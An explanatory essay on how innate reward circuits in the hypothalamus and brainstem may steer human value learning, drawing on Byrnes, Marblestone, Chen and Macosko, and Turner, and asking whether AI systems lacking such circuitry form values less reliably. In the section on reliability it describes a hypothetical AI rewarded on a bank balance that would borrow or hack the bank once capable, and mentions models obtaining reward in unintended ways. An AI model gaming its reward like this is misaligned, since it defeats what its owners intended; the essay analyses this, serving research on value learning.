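# Innate Reward Circuitry and How Humans and AI Systems Learn Values

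## What does it mean to say that built-in reward signals guide the learning of values?

Innate reward circuitry consists of neural circuits that mark some events as good or bad for an animal before it has learned anything about them. A newborn, for example, dislikes pain and enjoys food when hungry, without knowing what food is for. Genes direct the growth of these circuits, which in humans lie mainly in the hypothalamus and the brainstem, two small regions at the base of the brain. Their signals shape what the rest of the brain learns to seek and avoid.

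A value is broader than a reward signal. It is something that a person or an AI system cares about and acts for across many situations, such as honesty or the welfare of one's children. How people get from reward signals to values is an old question in psychology. Engineers now build systems that learn to act without any innate reward circuitry, and AI safety researchers have taken up the question to find out whether that matters. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, argues that it matters a great deal. He makes this argument in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, part of an online series that he last revised in January 2026.

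### Reward and the prediction of reward

In reinforcement learning, a learner improves by trial and error, without a teacher to show it the right move. It acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total over the long run. The reward function is the rule that turns what happens to the learner into that number. For a chess program, a programmer writes the rule, perhaps 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Byrnes points out that the same learning algorithm can get very good at chess or very good at Go, depending on the reward signal and the data it receives.

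Rewards tend to come late. A chess program may get none until the game ends, after it has made dozens of good and bad moves. Many such programs therefore keep a running prediction of the reward still to come, the reward estimate, and choose moves that lead to positions with a high one. Technical papers call this the value function, though "value" here means a number, not a value in the everyday sense. The program learns its reward estimate from experience and can get it wrong, whereas the programmer fixes the reward function in advance.

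Nobody writes down what counts as a reward for an animal. Sugar is rewarding only because some circuit in the animal detects it and responds to it as good. Byrnes assigns that job to what he calls the steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. He distinguishes it from a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and striatum and, in his view, starts life without useful content.

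The hypothalamus, just under the thalamus, links the nervous system to the hormones through the pituitary gland and helps regulate body temperature, water balance and sleep. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord, and its upper part, the midbrain, contains the dopamine neurons that figure in most theories of reward. On Byrnes's account, when the body runs short of food, circuits in these two regions produce the feeling of hunger, begin to reward the cortex for getting food, slow growth and fertility, and dull pain. The reward function therefore depends on the body's state, and the same food produces more reward when a person is hungry.

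### A bell, a lamp and a drop of sugar water

Suppose that a parent rings a small bell every time before giving a baby a drop of sugar water. Let the sweet taste be worth a reward of 1, and let the learning rate, the share of each surprise that the baby uses to correct its estimate, be 0.5. *Reinforcement Learning, An Introduction*, a set of online study notes, gives the rule for a constant learning rate. In words it is:

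new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

| Pairing of bell and sugar | Estimate before | Surprise (reward − estimate) | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

After n pairings, the estimate for the bell is 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. Each correction is smaller than the last, because a baby who already expects the sugar learns little from getting it.

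If the parent now switches on a lamp before giving sugar, instead of ringing the bell, the estimate for the lamp rises through the same numbers, 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875. If the parent still rings the bell occasionally without giving sugar, the estimate for the bell falls to about 0.44, then 0.22, then 0.11. A baby raised with the bell and a baby raised with the lamp will respond to different things, but both want sugar. The built-in signal determines what they seek, and they learn from experience which signs and actions lead to it.

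Changing the taste has a different effect. If the bell stays the same but the sugar is replaced with something bitter worth −1, the estimate for the bell goes 0, −0.5, −0.75, −0.875. The baby now turns away, even though the sound and the learning rule are the same. If the taste is worth 0, the estimate for the bell stays at 0. Byrnes makes the same point about MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, the post that announced his revisions. He says that with a reward function that always returned 0, MuZero would keep making random moves forever.

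Value can also spread backwards from the sugar to earlier cues. In the fuller method, temporal difference learning, the surprise at any moment is the current reward, plus the estimate for the next moment (discounted a little for delay), minus the estimate for the current one. Suppose the lamp comes on just before the bell, which already has an estimate of 0.875. No sugar has arrived yet, so, leaving the discount aside, the surprise is 0.875, and the estimate for the lamp rises by half of that the first time, from 0 to about 0.44. A chain of such links can lead a learner to care about things only distantly connected to anything its body needs.

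Evidence from newborns supports the choice of sugar in the example. *The Regulation of Energy Intake in Infancy*, a 2025 review, reports that newborns make more expressions of liking, such as lip smacking, for sugar solution than for water or bitter solutions. It also reports that sugar acts on the infant's own opioid system, well enough that clinicians give it for pain during injections. The difference in facial expressions is modest, with infants up to six months old showing only three to five percent more of them for sugar than for water. These expressions are also only indirect evidence of a reward signal.

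The evidence that brains use something like the arithmetic comes from dopamine neurons. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes a 1997 paper in which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared recordings from macaques with the theory. Between 55 and 80 percent of the recorded midbrain dopamine neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, did not respond to a fully expected one, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. These responses roughly match the surprise column of the table.

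A correlation like that could be a coincidence, so the causal test is stronger evidence. It builds on an effect that Leon Kamin found in rats in the 1960s. Once a bell reliably predicts food, an animal learns almost nothing about a lamp presented with the bell, because the food is no longer surprising. With the numbers above, the lamp would gain about 0.06 on its first trial rather than 0.5. Steinberg and colleagues artificially activated rats' dopamine neurons when the second cue was added, and the rats did learn about that cue.

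Researchers still dispute how exact the match is, and Dudhabhate and Costa expect them either to improve the standard model substantially or to drop it. Many dopamine neurons don't behave as the model predicts, and dopamine also takes part in learning without reward. These are real problems for the theory of dopamine, but they do less damage to the idea that built-in signals guide values, which requires only that some innate signal determine which outcomes count as good. An animal can learn facts about a maze, such as its layout, without reward, but it still needs a reason to go anywhere in it.

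### Drives, priors and learned values

An innate drive is a built-in preference or aversion. The baby's liking for sugar is one.

An evolved prior is a bias, present before experience, that makes some things easier to learn or more likely to be learned. Byrnes cites evidence that the newborn brainstem forces attention onto human faces and speech sounds. A baby who looks at faces a lot will learn a lot about them, whether or not those faces have brought anything good. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone describes a longer chain of learning, which Ullman, Harari and Dorfman modelled on a computer in 2012. Their simulated infant starts with a detector for one thing setting another in motion. It labels the likely mover a "hand", then works out where people are looking by assuming that eyes tend to follow hands. The model shows that this starting point is enough to learn from, but not that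 real infants learn this way.

Learned values involve concepts that no newborn could have. Byrnes gives the example of wanting to get out of debt, which is a value in the full sense for someone who organises their life around never owing money. The hypothalamus has no representation of debt. In Byrnes's view, the wish comes from innate drives and learned concepts together, and the drives are why the person cares about debt at all.

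The line between drives and priors is not always clear. Byrnes lists the pull towards faces and speech as a possible drive, and an engineer could well produce it by giving a small reward for attending to them. Still, one can exist without the other, and he thinks this happens in some people. He describes high-functioning sociopaths he has known as more interested in people than in toys, and able to answer questions about honour and justice correctly, but unmoved by either.

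### From the hypothalamus to AI, in four steps

Byrnes supplies most of the material for the argument about AI, though he does not number it this way:

1. Humans share the same innate reward circuitry.
2. That circuitry steers their learning towards predictable values.
3. AI systems do not have it.
4. Nothing in the training of AI systems does the same job.

If all four hold, AI systems should form values less reliably than people do.

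Humans share roughly the same reward circuitry, with some awkward exceptions. Even taste varies. *Early Eating Behaviours and Food Acceptance Revisited*, a 2016 review, describes an inborn dislike of bitterness that is much stronger in some people, called "supertasters". Social drives matter more for ethics, and Byrnes says only that neurotypical people have them. His evidence that others lack some of these drives comes partly from knowing a couple of sociopaths. That is thin evidence, though few would deny that such people exist. Comparisons of what people value in different societies are also evidence of how much of the circuitry humans share.

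The claim about predictable values is more ambitious. Byrnes asks why human and squirrel cortexes learn different things if both begin as similar learning machines. He answers that different reward signals steer them, such as signals for social status in humans and for burying nuts in squirrels. He adds that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting, sociality and aggression, and he expects the same in humans. He also relies on Hume's law, the principle that facts about what is cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. On this principle, a cortex that only predicts its inputs would have no source of motives. Byrnes acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's law.

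If he is right about all of this, his account explains why people differ from squirrels. It leaves open how much one person will resemble another, since people have much in common in their upbringing as well as in their hypothalamus. Psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the cortex has innate content of its own, would attribute part of the resemblance to that content. Useful evidence would separate the effects of innate circuits from those of upbringing. The account also needs a detailed mechanism by which a signal as crude as "sweet is good" could lead to something like a sense of justice.

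AI systems lack the brain's innate reward circuitry almost by definition. Marblestone says that developers do not train large language models the way Byrnes thinks the brain trains itself. They first pretrain the model to predict a very large body of text, then add rewards of their own choosing. Byrnes is mainly concerned with brain-like AGI, a still-hypothetical general AI that would learn continuously by reinforcement, with a reward function written by its programmers. He expects the programmers to include curiosity, because the system won't work without it, and to leave out the social drives, because nobody knows how the brain produces them.

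Byrnes's conclusion about AI therefore depends on the claim that nothing in AI training does what innate reward circuitry does in people. But language models learn from text written by people who had that circuitry, and some of its effects may carry over through the text. Byrnes partly agrees. He thinks that learning by imitation has real benefits and arguably lets language models follow instructions in a common-sense way, but that it also keeps them from figuring out much that humans haven't. One can therefore accept everything he says about the brain and brain-like AGI and still doubt that his conclusion applies to the AI systems people use today. The most direct evidence comes from experiments on trained models, which can show whether separate training runs end with the same values, whether those values survive pressure, and how often a model gets its reward in a way the designer never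 intended. Attempts to build something like an innate drive into an AI system are also relevant, since success would mean that the missing circuitry can be replaced.

### What "reliably" could mean

The claim that people form values reliably can mean three things. The first is uniformity, meaning that different people, or different training runs of an AI system, end up with the same values. The second is stability, meaning that the values hold in new situations and under further learning. The third is fidelity, meaning that the values match what the selection process favored or the designer intended. Any one of these can easily hold without the others.

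Byrnes gives the example of an AI system whose reward is the balance of a bank account. He predicts that this would work for a while and then fail catastrophically, once the system became competent enough to borrow money or hack into the bank's website. But the system might have cared about the balance throughout, and so might every copy from other training runs. Their values would then be perfectly stable and uniform but have no fidelity, because the owner wanted a profitable business and rewarded the account balance instead.

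In Marblestone's account, a young songbird has an inborn urge to copy its elders. It memorises a tutor's song and practises thousands of times, while dopamine neurons respond to how close each note comes to the memory. Two birds with different tutors will learn different songs, each a good copy, from the same innate circuitry. A song isn't a value, but in both cases a shared signal can make learners differ if it rewards matching the local example. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so the song stops changing.

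A hundred babies trained with the bell on the same schedule will all reach an estimate of 0.875, and all will lose interest within a few trials once the sugar stops, so what they learn is uniform but not stable. Addiction is closer to the opposite. Dudhabhate and Costa mention a theory, which they note is much disputed, that a drug produces a surprise signal that never shrinks. If every dose registered as a surprise of 1 whatever the user already expected, the estimate would go 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and keep climbing, while the estimate for sugar levels off. The resulting want can be very stable, though it serves nothing that natural selection favoured.

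Fidelity also needs a target, which differs between AI systems and animals. An AI system's designer has intentions, however badly expressed, but natural selection has none. The nearest thing it has to an aim is survival and reproduction, which Marblestone notes would be useless as a reward, since an animal would be dead or would have failed to mate by the time it could learn from it. Animals instead evolved to respond to stand-ins such as sweetness, warmth, play and company. People could agree completely about those and still do poorly at reproducing.

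## Is the brain divided into a part that learns and a part that is built in?

Byrnes places innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem and treats nearly all the rest of the brain as the part that learns. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he concludes from this division that all human desires, including the desire for justice, come directly or indirectly from the built-in part. His account would need revising if some aims were built into the cortex.

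### An earlier proposal

A precursor of this idea comes from work comparing brains with artificial neural networks. To train such a network, an engineer picks a cost function, which scores how badly the network is doing, and a learning algorithm adjusts its connections to lower the score. A reward function works in much the same way, except that learning raises the score. In *Towards an integration of deep learning and neuroscience*, Marblestone, Wayne and Kording (2016) suggested that brains learn this way too. They also proposed that different brain areas have different cost functions, that these change as a child develops, and that learning takes place within specialised structures, such as areas suited to short-term memory.

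Genes may supply the cost function, which sets a target that the brain learns to meet. Specifying a target may take far fewer biological resources than specifying the finished skill. For example, a brain area that comes to recognise faces might begin with a crude target such as two dots above a line, then learn to tell expressions apart using signals from areas that process social rewards.

Marblestone and colleagues proposed that the cost function for a patch of cortex could come from another area or from the patch itself, and that both genes and learning could shape it. They didn't divide the brain into a part that learns and a part that is built in. Byrnes makes a specific claim about where the built-in signals come from, so his version is easier to test.

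### Learning from scratch

*[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* sorts brain regions by whether they learn from scratch. Byrnes says a region does so if its outputs at first help the animal no more than random outputs would, and become useful only as the animal learns. He compares such a region to a neural network that starts with random connection strengths, or to a blank flash drive. The hippocampus, which stores memories, is his easiest case, since an animal with no memories has nothing to recall.

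A cortex that learns from scratch can still contain a lot of genetic information. Genes supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring, and settings such as how fast each area learns and at what age. Byrnes says a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still count as learning from scratch, though he doubts the real one is like that. His claim is therefore narrower than the old idea of the mind as a blank slate, and innate structure in the cortex doesn't by itself refute it.

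The built-in part of the brain can also change with experience. Byrnes cites a 2020 study by Stagkourakis and colleagues of a hypothalamic circuit that makes a mouse more aggressive if it keeps winning fights. A circuit in the rat hypothalamus raises the baseline appetite for salt after repeated, dangerous shortages. Byrnes thinks of these circuits as counters that each track one or a few quantities, whereas the learning subsystem adjusts billions or trillions of connections. If human drives work in a similar way, two people who start with the same reward function may have different ones by age forty.

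### Where the line runs

Until July 2024, Byrnes held that 96 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. This included the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and the whole telencephalon, the large forward part of the brain that contains the cortex and striatum. He has since excluded the thalamus and the pallidum, a set of structures deep in the telencephalon, and now puts the figure at more than 90 percent. Most of that is the cortex and striatum, which make up about 80 percent of the brain, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10 percent.

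Fei Chen and Evan Macosko, who study the brain's cell types at the Broad Institute, adopt Byrnes's two subsystems in their 2026 review article, *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, but draw the boundary slightly differently. Adam Marblestone, first author of the 2016 paper, gives his own version of the list in *Asterisk*.

| Region | Byrnes, since July 2024 | Chen and Macosko | Marblestone in Asterisk |
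|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex, hippocampus, striatum, cerebellum | Learning | Learning | Learning |
| Hypothalamus and brainstem | Steering | Steering | Steering |
| Pallidum | Partly steering, partly undecided | Steering | Contributes to steering |
| Thalamus | Not counted as learning, though it takes part in the cortex's learning | On neither list | On neither list |

Byrnes thinks that some of the pallidum is an extension of a brainstem system. He says the rest could belong to either the learning part or the built-in part, depending on where one decides that a learning algorithm's inputs and outputs begin. He also places the amygdala, which popular accounts often treat as a source of instinctive fear, in the learning part.

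This division resembles the triune brain, a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularised in the 1960s and 1970s, in which newer layers of brain grew on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes rejects that theory because the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had precursors of all its supposed layers. He thinks both subsystems are ancient and evolved side by side. Chen and Macosko agree, and they add that the steering subsystem handles compassion, social bonding and curiosity as well as base appetites. The evidence is weakest for those three drives, even though they matter most for human values.

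### Separate senses for each side

A mouse runs away from a dark shape that expands in the upper part of its view, because such a shape is often a bird swooping down. A detector in the mouse's brainstem connects directly to a circuit for running away. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, Byrnes explains that genes could not attach this response to the visual cortex instead, because they can only connect a response to neurons whose role they fix in advance. The cortex learns patterns from what the eyes take in, so there is no way to know beforehand which of its neurons, if any, will come to represent expanding dark shapes.

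On Byrnes's account, this division between learned and built-in parts is why brains process each sense twice. Visual signals go to the visual cortex and also to the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain. Taste signals go to the gustatory cortex and also to a cluster of cells in the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem. Fruit flies send smell signals to both the mushroom body, a learning centre, and a second region called the lateral horn. Byrnes's explanation seems better than that of the neuroscientist David Linden, who has cited the doubled senses as an example of clumsy design, because it covers several senses and animals as far apart as flies and people. It supports the claim that part of the brain is built in, but not the claim that the cortex learns from scratch, since a separate innate pathway would be just as useful to an animal whose cortex was already half organised at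 birth.

The innate pathway is also crude. The superior colliculus can detect a looming shape but not a colleague's disapproval. To address this limit, Byrnes proposes Thought Assessors, learned circuits that predict the upcoming activity of a given steering signal.

### Counting the kinds of neuron

Neuroscientists used to expect the greatest variety of neurons in the cortex, the region associated with higher thought. Richard Masland estimated in 2004 that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. This expectation became easier to test once researchers could measure which genes are active in each of millions of cells, group the cells by similarity, and locate each group in the tissue. In 2023, four papers in *Nature* presented atlases of the entire mouse brain made this way.

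The atlases contain thousands of distinct groups of cells, and the greatest variety of neurons is outside the cortex, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Different parts of the cortex have largely the same types of neurons, with modest local variations, and the same is true within each of the cerebellum, striatum and hippocampus. But most subregions of the hypothalamus and brainstem have types of their own, many of them very rare, some with only a few thousand neurons.

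Chen and Macosko compared the number of cell types in each region of the mouse brain with its number of neurons, for which they used a separate atlas. They describe the relation on each side as a power law:

number of types = c × (number of neurons)ᵃ

Here c is a constant, and the exponent a determines how quickly new types appear as regions get larger. They put the exponent below 1 in the learning subsystem and above 1 in the steering subsystem. If the exponents were 0.2 and 1.2, for illustration, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types in the learning subsystem and about 16 times as many in the steering subsystem. An exponent above 1 can't hold for ever larger regions, because there would be fewer and fewer neurons of each type, but it can hold over the range of sizes found in a mouse brain.

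Chen and Macosko attribute the contrast to what each part does. A general-purpose learning system improves with more copies of the same unit, as an artificial network improves with more connections. Extra copies take little genetic information to specify, which would help explain how the human cortex doubled in size relative to that of chimpanzees in only six million years. The steering subsystem handles many unrelated problems, and each needs its own circuit with its own inputs, outputs and timing, so a larger steering region does more kinds of things.

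### What the count can show

The number of cell types in the steering subsystem is not a measure of how complicated its reward function is. Chen and Macosko do infer an elaborate reward function, describing the subsystem as the organism's reward function and as covering a vast array of contingencies. But their best example of steering complexity is swallowing. A circuit in the medulla activates dozens of head muscles in a precise order, while taking account of breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway, and of what is in the mouth and stomach. This circuit needs many specialised cells but doesn't teach the cortex what to want. Chen and Macosko say that swallowing is one of hundreds of such patterns. Byrnes likewise says that sending signals to the learning subsystem is only one of the steering subsystem's tasks.

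The retina presents the same difficulty. It processes light, and it has dozens of distinct neuron types in precise circuits, many of them devoted to one specific computation. Such variety is good evidence that genes specify a circuit in detail, whatever the circuit is for. The thalamus presents a different difficulty. It is among the most varied regions in the atlases, but Byrnes thinks one of its main roles is to take part in the cortex's learning, so variety doesn't exactly match the division between the two subsystems.

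Marblestone and colleagues had expected each distinct cost function or learning rule to have its own molecularly identifiable cells or synapses, because evolution could then adjust one without disturbing the others. The atlases fit that expectation. But Marblestone and colleagues also warned that brain areas might differ because of their inputs or because of constraints unrelated to cost functions. To find out, they said, researchers would need to measure the cost functions themselves, which an atlas of gene activity doesn't do.

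The review is also not independent confirmation of Byrnes's theory. Chen and Macosko posted it as a preprint in February 2026, before peer review. They credit Byrnes with inspiring the subsystem concept and helping during the writing, and they thank Marblestone. Byrnes even uses their main analogy for the steering subsystem, "business logic" (a programmer's term for code that handles specific rules, such as those of a tax form). The atlases are better evidence because several research groups produced them, and the finding that deep regions have the most cell types does not depend on anyone's theory of values. However, Chen worked on one of the atlases, and they cover mice.

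### Switching drives on

Researchers can test what a group of cells does more directly by activating it. Chen and Macosko list rodent experiments in which stimulating particular groups of cells brought on thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea, and even the experience of social isolation. For thirst, Oka, Ye and Zuker (2015) identified one population of neurons that drives it and another that suppresses it. This separation, even for a simple bodily need, fits the idea that the steering subsystem grows by adding kinds of cell.

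Social drives matter more for the larger argument. In Asterisk, Marblestone describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that play a role in something like loneliness. An isolated mouse enters an unpleasant state that motivates it to seek company, and it interacts more than usual when it rejoins other mice. Hunger follows much the same pattern of shortage, drive and catching up. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found different hypothalamic neurons that combine an animal's internal state with social contact to control mating. The isolation experiment by Matthews and colleagues (2016), which Chen and Macosko cite, concerned dopamine neurons in the brainstem. The need for company therefore seems to involve innate circuits in more than one part of the brain.

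These results are good evidence that mammals have innate social drives, and they make it plausible that people do. They are far from showing that such drives teach values. If activating some cells makes an animal drink, those cells can produce the behaviour at that moment. A reward signal must also change what the animal does later, as artificially activating dopamine neurons did for the rats in Steinberg and colleagues' experiment.

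Human patients, unlike mice, can say what they feel. Chen and Macosko cite case studies in which electrical stimulation of the midbrain or hypothalamus caused despair, shame or déjà vu. For despair, they cite a 1999 report by Bejjani and colleagues of a temporary acute depression during high-frequency deep-brain stimulation. For shame, they cite a 2022 paper by Parvizi and colleagues on complex negative emotions from stimulation of the hypothalamus. A current in the hypothalamus can make someone ashamed when they have done nothing shameful, which fits Byrnes's view that the feeling comes from the steering subsystem while the reasons for it come from elsewhere.

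The stimulation evidence also fits other views. Stimulating the hypothalamus could produce a feeling that normally begins in the cortex and only passes through the hypothalamus. Two of the other cases are weaker still. The source for déjà vu is a paper on memory enhancement from stimulation of the hypothalamus and fornix, and the fornix is a bundle of fibres from the hippocampus, which is on the learning side. For extreme generosity, Chen and Macosko cite a set of cases about Parkinson's disease and dopamine, which is not a clear example of stimulation.

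Chen and Macosko point to recent clinical success in treating addiction with GLP-1 receptor agonists such as semaglutide. Hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem have the receptor for these drugs, and studies link the populations to the pleasure of taking an addictive drug, aversion to it, and relapse. Byrnes's theory would predict that a treatment acting on such cells could change what people crave. But the drugs also act in the striatum and hippocampus, so their success doesn't show which of the two parts of the brain the craving came from.

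### How much does the cortex contain at birth?

The other half of Byrnes's view, that the cortex starts out useless, is more controversial. He names Pinker, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby as opponents. Cosmides and Tooby think the mind has specialised innate modules. Byrnes also disagrees with researchers who describe the cortex as pretrained by evolution, much as an AI model can be trained on one task before learning another. He acknowledges that it is hard to tell where most neuroscientists stand, since few have posed the question.

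Another opponent is Tony Zador, a neuroscientist whose 2019 paper *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* emphasises what animals have before they learn. Byrnes replies that Zador treats the brain as a single thing and never considers that the cortex might differ completely from the brainstem. The reply is fair, since Zador can be right about animals and Byrnes about the cortex if an animal's innate abilities come from its brainstem. But settling the disagreement would require evidence about which part of the brain produces those abilities.

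The best evidence of that kind comes from newborns. If Byrnes is right, anything useful that a baby does without learning must come from outside the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. Blumberg and Adolph (2023) claim that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent at birth and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. They also say that researchers on child development have repeatedly credited the cortex with what the brainstem does. But experiments on babies are easy to misread. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music can produce the same response. Experiments on older babies are even harder to interpret, since a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

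Byrnes also relies on cortical uniformity, the idea that every part of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. If that is right, adults presumably use different parts for seeing, speaking and planning because those parts receive different inputs and training signals, just as engineers train similar networks to produce text, images or music. The atlases give this idea some support, because cell types vary little across the cortex, and so does the fact that infants sometimes recover fully from brain damage. Few neuroscientists think the uniformity is exact, and Byrnes doesn't either.

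Byrnes's most unusual argument starts from granule cells, tiny neurons that combine incoming signals in many different ways. An adult cerebellum has about 50 billion of them. Specifying even one yes-or-no choice per cell would take 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes, while the human genome holds less than 1 gigabyte. Byrnes infers that the fine wiring is random, so whatever receives these signals has to learn what they mean. Consistent with this, genetically identical fruit flies differ in the equivalent wiring. The argument is persuasive for the cerebellum but less so for the cortex, where genes could lay down a regular pattern by a simple rule without specifying each connection.

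A commenter on Byrnes's post made this objection with evidence from vision. Sensory and motor areas of the cortex contain orderly maps that recur in species separated by as much as 64 million years of evolution. Neurons in the visual cortex responded selectively to edges at particular angles even in animals that had never seen anything because experimenters had sewn their eyelids shut. Byrnes's definition can accommodate this evidence because it allows for learning in the womb, and he suggests that spontaneous waves of activity in the retina could serve as practice data. That may well be true, but allowing for learning before birth also makes his hypothesis hard to test, because almost any ability present at birth could then count as learned.

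Some knowledge that appears innate might be a training signal. Young babies seem to expect objects to continue existing from moment to moment. Marblestone and colleagues point out that this expectation can be written as a cost function that penalises a network when its representation of the world changes abruptly. Some networks trained this way develop features that resemble those of the visual system. On this view, the evolved prior would be a standard for judging perceptions rather than a ready-made idea, and a baby would learn about objects by trying to meet that standard.

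A visual cortex that could detect edges at birth would be a problem for Byrnes's definition, though he says he wouldn't be surprised by minor exceptions. For the question of values, a preference or aversion that arose in the cortex without learning would be a more damaging discovery, because detecting edges doesn't motivate anyone to act. None of the evidence above shows such a preference or aversion, but the human stimulation cases, which come closest to the question, can't rule one out. Byrnes is most persuaded by the satisfying explanations of other facts about the brain that he keeps finding when he assumes the cortex learns from scratch. That is a reason to keep working on the theory, but it is weak evidence for anyone who doesn't share his judgement of the explanations. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, describes the theory in Asterisk as "far from validated in its details".

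### One teaching signal or many

The signals that pass between the two parts are similarly uncertain. The surprise about reward is a single number, but Marblestone and colleagues argued in 2016 that reward is only one of the signals that train the brain. For example, a signal that trains one patch of the brain to recognise faces need not tell the animal that anything good has happened. In fruit flies, about twenty types of dopamine neuron each project to a different compartment of the mushroom body and train a separate response to smells there. The human brain could plausibly have a similar variety of training signals, which could be carried by its many small signalling molecules called neuropeptides.

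If that is right, some of the dopamine neurons that don't track surprise may serve a different function. But almost any mismatch between the theory and the data could be explained away like this, so researchers would have to specify in advance which signal trains which circuit, and then check. Marblestone and colleagues suggested two ways to do this. Researchers could disturb a circuit's connections and see whether learning restores them in the way that its supposed cost function predicts, which was already becoming feasible for areas that control movement. Or, once they knew which cells deliver the training signal, they could stimulate those cells to impose a target of their own and see whether the circuit learns to meet it.

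## How can a simple built-in signal produce a complex value?

Genes can make a newborn like sugar because the nerves that carry taste lead to a predictable place in the brainstem. Friendship has no such nerve, and a person's concept of a friend takes shape over years. If the cortex learns from scratch, genes can't specify which neurons will represent that concept. Yet most people feel something when they think of a friend in trouble, so the learned concept must somehow connect to the innate circuits that produce good and bad feelings.

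Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In Asterisk, Marblestone traces the term to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked how a thinking system connects abstract symbols to things in the world. Marblestone's example is the shame he would feel after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. On Byrnes's theory, that feeling comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no representation of a scientist or of admiration. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes pictures the cortex as a huge store of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". One pattern might encode that somebody finds you attractive, and the steering subsystem has to react to that pattern but not to neighbouring ones.

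### Why genes can't point to a concept

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, turned this puzzle into an argument in 2022. He starts with an engineer who wants to build an AI system that values trees. Before training, the engineer can't write a rule that checks inside the system for how many trees it believes exist and scores it accordingly. The system may well learn a concept of a tree much like ours, but training determines which connections encode it, and the engineer can't predict which ones.

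Turner thinks genes face the same obstacle. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person's concepts are probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts with random connections.
2. Where a concept forms, and in what code, therefore depends on learning. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. A circuit that responds to thoughts of death would need a connection to the neurons that encode death, but genes set out the plan for the circuit before that code exists.
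4. So genes can't build such a circuit, and can't attach fear to the thought of death directly.

The same reasoning applies to thinking about one's family, noticing a sunk cost, or judging that someone has higher status. Sensory signals are different because they arrive at fixed places. Turner is willing to suppose that genes build a crude detector for cute faces, connect it to the retina's output cells, and have it release reward.

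He accepts that genes shape the adult mind by setting up its learning, as a programmer shapes a trained network. But he claims that the built-in parts must be fairly simple, and that values and biases come from how those parts interact with experience. His argument is most straightforward if the cortex starts completely blank, but it doesn't require that.

One objection is that concepts might form in predictable places. If the visual cortex always learns edges in one area and shapes in another, perhaps the concept of a person usually forms at a similar distance from both, and a built-in circuit could look for it there. Turner answers that people blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit that checked the usual place would miss their concept of a person, yet blind people care about others. One critic doubted that this resolves the objection, since neuroscientists know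 little about how a brain's physical layout relates to the algorithm it runs.

Genes might also specify a concept by example. They could encode a few rough pictures of trees, and a circuit could later search the grown brain for the neurons that respond to them most strongly. The pictures could be vague because they would only have to pick out the best match among the concepts already in the brain. Turner accepts that this could work in theory but thinks it would probably fail in practice. On death, others on his side of the debate say that children often have to hear from adults that it isn't just a long sleep. They also say that anyone who cares about other things can work out that death would put an end to those things.

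The objection from evolutionary history is harder to answer. Animals regulated hunger and avoided danger long before they had a cortex. Evolution could have tied the newer brain to those older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. A cortex that learns to predict fear in the body will form concepts that are linked to fear from the start, such as that of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon, so no circuit has to locate them afterward. Turner agreed that he should have discussed this more, but asked what evidence there was that this process extends to abstract concepts.

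Turner has also published his changing estimates of the chance that genes reach several interesting kinds of thought. He raised the estimate from 4 percent to 8 after a conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo, then lowered it to 3 in August 2022, partly because of a 1950s dispute about pecking in chicks. Konrad Lorenz had called the pecking innate. His critic Lehrman replied that the label explained nothing, and cited research by Kuo that traced pecking to movements inside the egg. In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30 percent. By then engineers had developed gradient routing, a way to make a neural network store what it learns from certain data in a chosen part of the network. If a learning rule can put a concept roughly where someone wants it, genes might manage something similar in the cortex, though Turner says it isn't clear that they do.

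So the argument is weaker than it looked in 2022, and much of it depends on the word "directly". Genes can indirectly affect how much people seek power or punish cheats, so evidence from twins that genes matter to such traits wouldn't refute Turner. He wants to know how genes have that effect.

### Crude detectors as teachers

One way a simple signal can produce a complex value is through built-in sensory detectors. The superior colliculus, for example, responds to faces, movement and threats before the cortex has learned what a face looks like. A detector like this can trigger a reflex, but it can also prompt the rest of the brain to learn from whatever is happening when it responds.

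A built-in signal doesn't have to be accurate to train the cortex. Byrnes points out that a built-in spider detector would respond to simple patterns of shape and movement, so it would fire for centipedes and harmless spiders and miss a venomous spider that was sitting still. But when the detector fires, the cortex receives much more information than the detector uses, so it can learn a better concept of a spider than the detector's.

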